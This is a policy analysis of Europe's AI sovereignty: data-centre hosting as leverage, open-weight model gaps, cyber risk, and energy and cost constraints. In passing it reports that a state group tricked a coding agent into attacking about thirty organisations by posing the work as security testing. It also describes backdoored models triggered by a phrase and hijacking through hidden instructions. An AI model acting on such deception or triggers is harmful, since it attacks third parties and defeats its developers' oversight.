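A guarantee would last longer if the penalty were automatic. For example, a data centre's permit could lapse if its owner stopped serving European customers. Then 27 governments wouldn't have to agree on a response during a crisis. But companies might refuse to build on those terms, since they would lose their sites for obeying an order from their own government. The Future Society mentions another possible term, a guaranteed share of the computing capacity that Europe hosts. Officials could check fairly easily whether an operator had set aside that share, but the capacity would be of limited use without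 good models to run on it.

The closest test of trading hosting for access is in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce said that G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it and that American hyperscalers would use it to serve customers across the region. SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft to get the new chips first, followed by other American cloud companies. Microsoft was already G42's biggest customer and had invested $1.5 billion in it.

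In return, the UAE mainly got a promise of chips. A source familiar with the country's AI plans told The National (2025) that "approved UAE entities will have access to the chips they need". *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* lists the many conditions the UAE accepted for this, which include regular audits, third-party checks, oversight by both governments and Emirati investment in American digital infrastructure.

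The deal didn't make delivery automatic. G42 was due to get about a fifth of the chips, but in July 2025 the Commerce Department didn't plan to approve that share, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). The first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, a year after the deal was announced, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy expected the first 500 megawatts of the campus to open in 2026.

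The Emirati case is good evidence that offering to host data centres can help a country get chips, but it is little evidence either way about access to models. The partnership didn't exempt Emiratis from the June 2026 order, which applied to all foreigners. This isn't a fair test of hosting as leverage, however, because the campus was still under construction and a shutdown would have done American companies very little harm.

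CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* suggests that the partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia could become templates for later American deals. Europe could ask for better terms because it has a much larger market and ASML's lithography machines. But if Washington followed the Emirati model, it would offer chips one licence at a time, ask for investment in the United States, and keep the right to inspect the sites.

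### Four arrangements, and the problem of gifts

Computing power in Europe does not have to be American-owned, and other arrangements would give European governments different options in a dispute.

| Arrangement | What Europe could do in a dispute | What would keep running | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-owned site | Cut the power | Nothing at that site | Europeans lose the service too |
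| European-owned site rented to American developers | End the lease and reuse the chips | European or open-weight models, after a changeover | The owner loses its main customer |
| Reserved public capacity | Keep using the reserved share | Models that public bodies have the right to run | Too small to put pressure on Washington |
| European-run open-weight models | Use them instead of American models | Versions already downloaded | Weaker models, and no guarantee of the next version |

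European-owned sites with American tenants would give Europe the best position, because it could withhold as much capacity as with American-owned sites and Europeans could then put the chips to other uses. But getting enough of them built would be difficult, because few European companies have the money or the customers. An owner with loans to repay would also resist ending its biggest contract for the sake of foreign policy, so the government might have to compensate it.

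The AI gigafactories combine this arrangement with reserved public capacity. The reserved capacity would be useful in a crisis, but the programme is far too small to worry the US government.

European-run open-weight models make Europe less vulnerable to a cut-off, though they give it nothing to withhold. They still need European computing power for inference, which European policy has neglected. A paper published by the FES, a German political foundation, describes "handover blindness", in which developers train models on public European supercomputers and then hand them over to American hyperscalers to run. Kaltheuner cites DeepL, a translation company in Cologne that trained its own models on European machines but recently made an agreement with Amazon's cloud business to serve customers worldwide. She calls this a "brutal business decision" rather than a lack of commitment to Europe.

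Hosting American companies could strengthen that pull. In *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, a Future Society report on European AI sovereignty, Moës, Lorente and colleagues (2026) divide sovereignty into five aims, including economic competitiveness and resilience, and argue that current EU policy leaves the conflicts between them implicit. An American-financed data centre would probably create such a conflict. It could bring investment and faster AI services, but the better those services were, the more European companies would build on them and the more a cut-off would harm them.

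The Future Society leaves this question open in its August mapping and asks whether foreign involvement could deepen the dependence it was meant to reduce. Kaltheuner is more certain. She accepts that the hardware could run any large model, but compares the build-out to "a quickly depreciating factory for someone else's cars", because its size depends on demand for the products of a few American companies.

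Negele replied in their debate that investors will put this money into computing power anyway, so Europe is better off if more of it goes to European sites. That answers the objection only if European companies grow alongside the American ones. Otherwise, each new American-owned site slightly strengthens Europe's threat but also slightly weakens its fallback.

The capacity that Europe would still control after a dispute therefore matters as much as the capacity it could switch off. In the example of 40 gigawatts out of 55, Europe would still have the other 15, more than seven times what it is expected to have at the end of 2026. European companies could do a great deal with that, but only if the models they could still run were good enough to replace the ones they had lost.

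## How much does Europe lose without the best models?

If the United States cut Europe off from its best models, Europeans could still run the open-weight models they had already downloaded. In December 2026 the strongest of these is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which by one measure is about three months behind the best closed model. In *Europe 2031*, losing access to frontier models ruins much of the European economy, but only after Washington and Beijing have banned open-weight releases and removed this fallback. While Europe has the fallback, the damage depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones and on who needs the best model.

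### Three months behind, or ten

Two Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 made open-weight models look much more competitive. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a month later. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of text answers and cost 40% less.

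A good result on one test of one skill is weak evidence of the overall gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. It measures an open-weight model's gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days by 3 December. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

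Other groups use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own evaluations. So does Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

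| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model, overall | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI (2026), July | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
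| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | about 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably tune their models more aggressively for public benchmarks, which would explain why those models do worse on private benchmarks. The average gap also depends on the definition of catching up. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open model as level once the older closed model is no longer significantly better, but would get six if the open model had to score strictly higher.

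A gap of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but scored 51 on an index where the newly released Fable 5 scored 60. All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that American developers haven't released.

Six months is a reasonable working estimate of how far the best open-weight models lag behind the frontier, and three is probably too optimistic for difficult work. European models are further behind. Negele and colleagues put the gap at six to twelve months in late 2025, and a year later the two open-weight leaders that Raschka identifies are Chinese and American. For now, if Europe lost access to the best models, it would mostly have to run open models developed elsewhere.

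### What a six-month delay costs

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. If an open model is *m* months behind, the tasks it can handle are shorter than the frontier model's by this factor:

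2^(−*m*/3.6)

For six months, that is 2^(−1.67), or about 0.31. The best public models reach 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, which gives the following results.

| Months behind | Task length compared with the frontier | If the frontier is at 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 15 hours |
| 6 | 31% | 8.5 hours |
| 9 | 18% | 4.8 hours |
| 12 | 10% | 2.7 hours |

This assumes that a model six months behind on an index is also six months behind on long tasks, but it may be further behind. AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking exercises and nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack, although AISI ran fewer long tests than short ones.

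A model that handles tasks a third as long can still be worth far more than a third as much. Many office tasks take a person less than two hours, well within the range of both models. A company can also split a 27-hour job into four parts and have an employee check each one. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, expected GLM-5.2 to manage most of the work he gives American models, "with a bit more hand-holding and manual review". The loss is much greater where only a finished result has value and nobody can do the part the model can't.

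Europe also loses less from a delay than from never getting the model. Suppose the best models add 1% to economic output every year, and European companies get each one six months late but use it equally well. European output would always be about 0.5% below what it could have been, a loss of roughly €90 billion a year for an EU economy of €18 trillion. If AI added 5% a year, the loss would be about 2.5%. These losses would be large but not ruinous. They would be far worse if the delay kept growing, or if companies with the newest model took customers from those without it.

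### Whether most companies need the newest model

Barczentewicz gives good reasons to think the best models are worth their price. For his most demanding work, he considers anything weaker a waste of time. Getting a cheaper model to perform well often takes an expert, whose pay can exceed the savings. He uses small models for legal research, but relies on a frontier model to write the code, assign the tasks and check the results. A European company without a frontier model might therefore get less out of its cheap models too.

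Customers have so far been willing to pay for the best models. In August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, mostly from coding and similar work. Sacra's estimate for the end of October was higher, even though Kimi K3 had been available for three months by then. Either customers thought the difference in quality was worth the money, or switching was too much trouble.

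The opposing view is that models will become commodities, products so alike that buyers choose on price. The industry analyst Ben Thompson argues that open-weight models could become good enough for most purposes. Prices would then fall towards the cost of running a model, and most of the profit would go to the companies that supply chips and data centres. In that case Europe wouldn't have to bargain for access, because it could buy nearly identical models from many suppliers.

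Some evidence supports this too. Cloutier and colleagues say that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic rich. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, processes 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice what OpenAI handled for outside developers in late March. People use cheap tokens more freely, though, so the work isn't necessarily worth twice as much. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open models.

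AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on hacking tasks that both models always solved. In the same comparison between the older Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost 28 cents.

Both sides can be right about different kinds of work. An ability that was new in spring may be cheap by winter, while customers still pay heavily for whatever only the newest model can do. Europe's loss then depends on how much of its economy's work requires the newest model, and for most firms that is probably a small share.

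Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a technology, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. The last step usually takes longest. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around electric motors. If AI spreads in a similar way, a company that needs five years to reorganise will lose little if a model arrives six months late.

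Danish firms were far more likely than Romanian ones to report using AI in 2024, although both could buy the same American models, so access to models probably doesn't explain the gap. Negele and colleagues found the early evidence on AI agents in office work inconclusive, with some surveys suggesting productivity gains and others almost none. One common obstacle was badly organised company data, which a better model alone may not fix.

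But Anthropic's revenue is hard to reconcile with decades of delay. Sacra estimates that by October 2026 the company was earning more in a month than it had in all of 2025. Revenue measures customers' spending rather than their gains, and much of it comes from software work, where a computer can quickly test the result. Still, parts of the economy are clearly adopting AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors.

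For most European companies, learning to use AI well will matter more than having the newest model. The main exceptions are companies, such as software developers and financial traders, whose direct rivals have a better model. They could lose business within months.

### Claude Mythos and the time defenders have

A hospital's cyber security depends on the AI models its attackers use as well as its own. Even an organisation with no use for a frontier model can be harmed when a criminal gets one.

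Anthropic reported that a preview of Claude Mythos found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Selected organisations use the model through Project Glasswing to find and repair such flaws before attackers have a similar model. AISI therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. Once an equally capable open-weight model appears, anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

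Kimi K3 had not reached that level in July. British and American government testers gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs website code in Google's Chrome browser. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it made some progress but never ran code of its own choosing, which the best closed models did on about 20 of the 41. In a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. CAISI notes that its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But even one success in ten means that criminals no longer need a closed model to break into a poorly defended network.

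If open models lag by four to seven months, a two-month wait for Mythos would use up 29 to 50% of a European electricity company's preparation time. The eighteen-day suspension in June would have taken 8 to 15%. These figures are only illustrative, because AISI warns that the past gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos's unusually large jump in April.

Europe's access to Mythos is weak even without an export order, because Anthropic chooses the users and the White House has objected to adding more, many of which would be European. Europeans benefit when an American partner finds a flaw in a common browser, because everyone gets the repair, but those partners have little reason to examine a German hospital's patient-record software. Repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's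 developers had published but not yet sent to users. Organisations that install updates slowly are exposed for even longer.

Weaker models remain useful for defence. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published by The Next Web, reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Woodward and Rogoyski think such models can sort through security logs, review code and prioritise repairs. The AI-run attacks observed so far have mostly exploited old problems such as default passwords and missing updates, which an organisation can fix without AI. But Woodward and Rogoyski call a weaker model "a floor, not parity", since attackers can also misuse the best closed models. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations by telling it the work was security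 testing.

Security is therefore the best argument for guaranteed access to frontier models, but it supports access for only some users. National cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used European software need a model like Mythos soon after their American counterparts get it. The average company depends on these organisations having the model, but doesn't need its own access for security. A guarantee limited to these organisations would be much easier to negotiate than one for the whole European economy.

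### The risks of relying on Chinese weights

Chinese companies could stop publishing their best models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, so Europe doesn't depend on any one of them. But an order from Beijing could stop them all from publishing, and some already withhold models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's own service.

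The United States might also restrict these models. After reports in July that Washington was considering this, a group representing 179 founders and companies objected, and Microsoft, Nvidia and Mistral signed a separate statement in favour of open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of important models and the computers to run them, but those copies would quickly become outdated. If releases stopped when the best open model was six months behind, a year later it would be eighteen months behind. At the rate of progress METR reports, it would then handle tasks about 3% as long as the newest model could.

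Chinese open models may also depend on American ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a White House science adviser accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's work, or training its model on a stronger model's answers. If that is how Chinese developers keep up, American companies could slow them by blocking the practice. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects that such a crackdown, together with export controls on chips, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

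Hidden flaws are harder to assess. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it reads a particular phrase, then write insecure code. Running the model on European servers keeps data in Europe but doesn't remove such a flaw, and nobody can find it just by inspecting trillions of parameters. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 complied with requests to help develop cyberattacks, but it seemed better than other Chinese open models at resisting hijacking, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads. A ministry that considers the risk too high could use Amazon's Ergo instead and accept a model about three months older.

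Europe needs computing power to run whichever model it chooses. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), which take up 1.5 terabytes even if compressed to four bits each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a single copy needs at least 19 chips, plus memory for users' requests. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running models for a country's government and critical services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Replacing American models across European industry would take far more chips, and companies couldn't install them within weeks of a cut-off.

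## Can Europe power, supply and pay for the build-out?

To host 15% of the world's AI computing power in 2031, Europe would have to expand its capacity from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 55, almost doubling it every year for five years. The electricity grid is probably a harder obstacle than the money, because American companies could provide much of the money but not the grid connections.

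### Electricity for 55 gigawatts

If the data centres ran at full power all year, they would use

55 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 480 terawatt-hours (TWh)

In her critique of *Europe 2031*, Frederike Kaltheuner cites this figure and points out that it is more electricity than Germany used in 2024. It is also nearly a fifth of the roughly 2,500 TWh the EU uses each year, although some of the data centres would be outside the EU, in Norway and the UK.

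Real data centres use less. In Epoch AI's model of a typical one-gigawatt American site, the servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and cooling and other equipment add 14% to their consumption. If the 55 gigawatts is the maximum draw of whole sites, they would use about 340 TWh a year. If it covers only the servers, cooling and other equipment raise the total to about 390 TWh. Europe would therefore need the equivalent of 14 to 16% of the EU's present electricity consumption for AI alone.

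The EU aims to triple its total data-centre capacity. El Folio's *Los centros de datos podrían costar 73.560 millones a la UE* (2026) reports a study by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, which puts present capacity at 16.76 gigawatts. Tripling it would give about 50 gigawatts, less than the 55 that *Europe 2031* wants for AI. The EU's data centres would then use 358 TWh a year by 2032, up from 119, and the increase alone would exceed Spain's total electricity consumption.

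### More than two trillion dollars

Building and equipping a data center costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Chips and other computing hardware account for $30 billion of this, and the building, electrical equipment, cooling and land for the other $14 billion.

| | Default for 2031 | 15% target for 2031 |
|---|---|---|
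| Total capacity | 21 GW | 55 GW |
| New capacity after 2026 | 19 GW | 53 GW |
| Electricity at full load | 184 TWh a year | 482 TWh a year |
| Electricity at 71% load | 131 TWh a year | 342 TWh a year |
| Chips and other hardware | $570 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| Buildings, power equipment and land | $270 billion | $740 billion |
| Total cost of new capacity | $840 billion | $2.3 trillion |

Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, gives estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to more expensive chips. At these estimates, the 15% target would cost between $1.9 trillion and $3.2 trillion.

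Spread over five years, $2.3 trillion is about $470 billion a year, roughly twice the EU's annual budget of some €190 billion. The €10 billion of public money for the AI gigafactories would pay for about a quarter of a gigawatt. Only the large American companies spend on the necessary scale. In October, *Fortune* reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion worldwide in 2026. To fund the build-out, they would have to spend nearly two-thirds of that sum in Europe every year.

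Spending would continue after 2031, because chips need replacing long before buildings do. Owners would have to replace the first chips at about the time the last sites opened. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. The figure rises to $13 billion if the chips last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. At those rates, 55 gigawatts would cost between $385 billion and $715 billion a year.

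Europe's slow grid connections are a bigger disadvantage than its electricity prices. At the American price in Epoch AI's model, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity makes up only about 7% of a site's annual cost. EU industrial prices were 158% higher than American ones in 2023, and paying that much more for electricity would raise a European site's total costs by about 11%. A developer short of computing power would probably pay the extra 11% to open a year earlier.

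### Waiting for the grid

Companies can build a data centre in one to two years, but in the EU they may wait two to ten years for a grid connection, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025). In Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, the average wait is seven to ten years. Dublin and Amsterdam have had to pause new projects, yet companies still plan most of their new capacity in the established hubs. In December 2026, Hale reported in *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected* that long waits were still delaying projects.

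Britain's queue shows how hard it is to tell serious projects from speculative ones. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) reports that the energy regulator, Ofgem, counted about 315 data-centre projects totalling 73 gigawatts. Only about 2 gigawatts are connected. All of Britain rarely uses more than 50 gigawatts at once, so companies can't seriously expect to build everything in the queue. Ofgem has proposed a fee, which could discourage weak applications and let others move up.

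The IEA also recommends connection agreements that let the grid operator reduce a site's supply when electricity is short. The operator could then connect the site before finishing every grid upgrade. Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, estimates that shifting about 20% of data centres' daily demand to times of abundant clean power would save consumers €1.7 billion a year and avoid 20 TWh of fossil-fuel generation.

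Data-centre owners have little reason to cut their power use just to save on electricity. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $970,000 an hour to own and run, and the electricity for an hour at full power costs only about $95,000, so switching off expensive chips to avoid a high power price rarely pays. Owners would be much more willing to accept occasional cuts in exchange for getting a grid connection several years earlier.

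### Faster permits and ready-made sites

A data centre also needs construction, land-use and environmental permits, which often take more than 48 months. By contrast, Janků and colleagues note that xAI got its first Memphis site running in about four months, partly because it took over an abandoned factory that already had most of its permits.

CADA would require every member state to designate at least one "data centre acceleration zone". According to Inside Global Tech, authorities there would have at most 12 months to decide on a project, and a baseline permit for the zone would already cover some of the requirements. The Commission could also declare individual data centres "strategic projects" and give them easier access to EU funds.

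The Centre for Future Generations wants to go further with Special Compute Zones, which its *AI data centres in Europe* describes in detail.

| | Today | CADA's acceleration zones | Special Compute Zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for permits | Often more than 48 months | At most 12 months | At most 180 days |
| Procedure | Several authorities, one after another | Simplified, with a baseline permit | One online portal, with authorities working in parallel |
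| Basis for approval | Case by case | Baseline permit plus a simplified review | Automatic if the project meets published conditions |
| Sites | The developer finds one | At least one zone in each member state, preferably on previously developed land | Approved in advance, with 200 MW at first and 500–1,000 MW by 2030 |

In a Special Compute Zone, the government would assess the environmental effects of building there before any company applied. A developer would then only have to show that its project met the conditions, for instance on noise and water use. The government would have 180 days to decide and, as in Shamir and Negele's version, a missed deadline would count as approval. The same limit would apply to power plants and grid works for the zone.

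The centre's main precedent is Spain, which simplified environmental reviews for some renewable-energy projects in 2022 and reportedly halved their permitting times. But unlike a solar farm, a data centre needs electricity from the grid, so a quick permit is less useful if the grid operator can't connect it for seven years.

Old coal plants are the most valuable part of the proposal because many still have grid connections of 500 to 1,000 megawatts, which would take years to build from scratch. The Greek power company PPC is already building data centres in former lignite mines. But Europe would need 53 to 106 such sites to add 53 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt Special Compute Zone in each of the 27 member states would supply only about half that amount.

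CADA will probably come too late to make much difference by 2031, since most of its rules wouldn't apply before late 2028. Even if a government had its zone ready on the first day, a data centre there would need a year for permits and one to two years for construction, so it would open between late 2030 and late 2031. Any wait for a grid connection would delay it further. National governments could move sooner by opening suitable sites under their own laws.

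### Chips, workers and neighbours

Europe would have to buy its chips in a market where the largest buyers have already placed their orders. ICLE, drawing on research by SemiAnalysis, reports that AI chips take about 60% of the output of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2026 and should take 86% in 2027. TSMC can't expand quickly because the dust-free halls that house its machines take years to build. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities, is also scarce. The price of renting an H100, an older AI chip, rose by about 40% in the five months to March 2026.

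An American-owned build-out is easier to supply than a European-owned one, because American companies have already ordered chips and could install some of them in Europe. A European cloud company would have to join the queue for chips and pay the going price.

The EU has tried to improve its position through trade policy. In August 2025 it said it intended to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, but at $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt, these would equip only about 1.3 gigawatts. The Commission's July 2026 letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm are meant to give the gigafactory consortia "seamless access" to hardware, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. A letter of intent is much weaker than an order with a delivery date, and it can't override an American export rule. The letters should help the gigafactories, but that programme is only roughly one gigawatt.

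A shortage of skilled workers could also delay the build-out. Data-centre builders need electricians and high-voltage engineers, and so do the grid operators, wind-farm developers and heat-pump installers whose work Europe also wants to speed up. If data-centre builders attract these workers with higher pay, the grid upgrades that data centres depend on may take longer.

Local opposition is harder to measure. *Majority of Europeans polled want rules to limit new data centre impacts* (Beyond Fossil Fuels, 2025) reports that most respondents wanted limits on how new data centres affect energy, water and the economy. A campaign group commissioned the poll, and wanting rules is different from wanting a ban. But hundreds of the planned sites are in regions short of water, according to *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation by the journalism group Investigate Europe.

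Special Compute Zones could make opposition worse. Residents now object when a company applies to build, but in a zone the government would settle most questions before anyone knew which company was coming. The centre would still allow formal challenges for about three months, and it prefers old industrial land away from homes. Towns with a closed power station may well welcome a data centre, but a government that needs dozens of sites will also have to use places that don't want one.

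### Who would pay and who would gain

A data centre's owner pays for its electricity, but other customers may also pay more if the site requires new power lines or pushes up the price of power. Beyond Fossil Fuels estimates that tripling the EU's data-centre capacity could add €73.6 billion to energy costs between 2027 and 2032, with €28.8 billion for grids and €44.8 billion for gas. That is about €12 billion a year, or roughly €60 per household if households paid all of it, though industry would bear part of the cost. The gas estimate also depends on how much renewable power Europe builds.

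The Spanish government reached a more alarming result in an assessment supporting its draft decree on data centres. It compared connecting 10 gigawatts without new rules with connecting one gigawatt under them. It estimated that by 2030 the larger build-out would triple the total variable cost of generating electricity, double the running hours of gas plants and raise carbon dioxide emissions by 65% (Cándido, 2026, *Spain's government estimates that data centres will increase electricity bill*). Household bills wouldn't necessarily triple, because variable cost is only part of a bill and the total rises partly because power plants would generate much more electricity, which the data centres would pay for. The government also had a reason to make the unregulated case look bad, but its assessment is still a strong argument for conditions. Spain now requires large new data centres to get 80%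 of their electricity from renewables, El Folio reports.

Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) estimates that limiting data-centre demand and building renewables faster could save Irish households hundreds of euros each over a decade. The estimate combines the two policies, so it doesn't show how much data centres alone add to bills.

The effect on the climate depends on where companies build. Schmidt and Joyner estimate that Europe's data centres now cause about 17 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions a year. This could rise to around 130 million if companies built roughly 800 planned sites at full capacity, which they consider unlikely. Companies keep much of the data secret, so the estimate relies partly on planning documents and satellite images. Europe 2031 favours Nordic hydropower, French nuclear and Iberian solar, which produce far lower emissions than coal or gas. But a data centre that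 takes existing clean power leaves less for everyone else, unless somebody builds more. Because the EU caps emissions from power stations, part of the damage would take the form of higher carbon prices for other industries.

Construction is the part of the build-out that would benefit European companies most. About two-thirds of the $2.3 trillion would pay for hardware, most of it from American and Asian suppliers. Much of the other $740 billion would go to builders, electrical-equipment makers and landowners in Europe. The European Data Centre Association expects data centres that rent out space to contribute €83.8 billion to Europe's economy in 2030, up from €30 billion in 2023, though its figures may be generous because it represents the industry.

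A finished data centre employs few people for its size, so a town gains more from taxing the site than from its wages. But the tax revenue may also be small. In its American model, Epoch AI assumes no sales tax on equipment because most states exempt it. Kaltheuner expects American companies to ask Europe for similar tax breaks, as well as looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity. A government that grants all of these to win a data centre might gain little besides computing power on its soil.

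### If AI investment collapses

Kaltheuner also warns that investors may stop paying for the build-out. She notes that the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, have warned of a sharp market correction. Companies may invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by 2031, and some finance long-lived data centres with loans they must repay or renew much sooner. If lenders lost confidence, a company could run out of money even while demand for AI was growing.

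The largest companies have less spare cash than they used to. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can draw on savings or borrow for some time, but if they had to cut spending, they would probably cut distant projects first, and many European sites would still be at an early stage.

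American ownership would protect Europe from part of the loss, because the owners and their lenders would have paid for the chips. Europeans would still have paid for grid upgrades through their electricity bills, and might have lent to or guaranteed some projects. Unused chips become outdated within a few years, but a factory or a battery site could use a grid connection for decades. Governments could reduce the risk by making developers pay for connections in advance and by choosing sites where industry would need the power anyway.

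Some Europeans hope a crash would create room for European companies. Kaltheuner doubts it, because large American technology companies are more likely to survive a crash than European start-ups.

### What Europe could build by 2031

A target of 55 gigawatts by 2031 is out of reach. To meet it, Europe would have to open more than ten gigawatt-scale sites every year, starting in 2027. According to Quartz (2026), which cites Epoch AI, the first five AI data centres of that size were due to open in 2026, each belonging to a different large company. Europe would have to build at twice that pace, with longer grid queues and most of the sites not yet chosen.

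Even the default of 21 gigawatts looks optimistic. In late 2025 the IEA expected Europe's data-centre capacity to grow by 70% between 2024 and 2030, although announced projects would have added 130%. Growth of 70% from the 16.76 gigawatts in the Beyond Fossil Fuels study would add about 12 gigawatts, including ordinary data centres. The €176 billion that the industry association expects companies to invest by 2031 would pay for the buildings and power equipment of about 15 gigawatts, or for less than 5 gigawatts if it also has to cover chips.

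Both forecasts may be too low, since American companies have raised their spending sharply since 2025. On present policies, Europe seems most likely to end up with 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI capacity. It might reach 25 or 30 if several governments began reusing old power-station sites in 2027 and American companies committed to those sites early. Even then, it would have to open about five gigawatts a year, at an annual cost of more than $200 billion.

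Thirty gigawatts would be about 8% of the 373 gigawatts that *Europe 2031* forecasts for the world. It would be 15% only if the world built about 200 gigawatts, and even that share would give Europe leverage only if a chip shortage, rather than weak demand, had kept the total that low.

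## What a build-out would do to AI risks and to European standards

Even 25 or 30 gigawatts would require American investors and much faster permits. Some critics fear that a build-out on those terms would speed up AI development and weaken the European rules it is supposed to protect. Defenders of the build-out answer that Europe can't reduce the risks of AI, or protect much else, until it has some power over the companies that develop AI.

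### Securing agency first

The two sides debated this in July 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Sarah Weiler, a doctoral researcher who studies how governments make foreign policy when the evidence is inconclusive, started the exchange with *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry* (2026). She shares the frustration with European inaction, but objects that the story leads readers to one danger, dependence, and one remedy, data centres, without arguing openly for either. In her view, it assumes either that more data centres won't speed up AI or that faster AI isn't worth resisting. She also objects that it treats the conflict as between countries, when it may be between a few very powerful companies and everybody else.

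A forum member writing as EffectiveAdvocate replied that the story was meant to prompt action, like a fire alarm rather than a fire-safety report, and deliberately left out what Europe should do with its agency. In this view, losing control to a handful of foreign companies is itself a dangerous concentration of power, and Europe can't do much about the other dangers without leverage.

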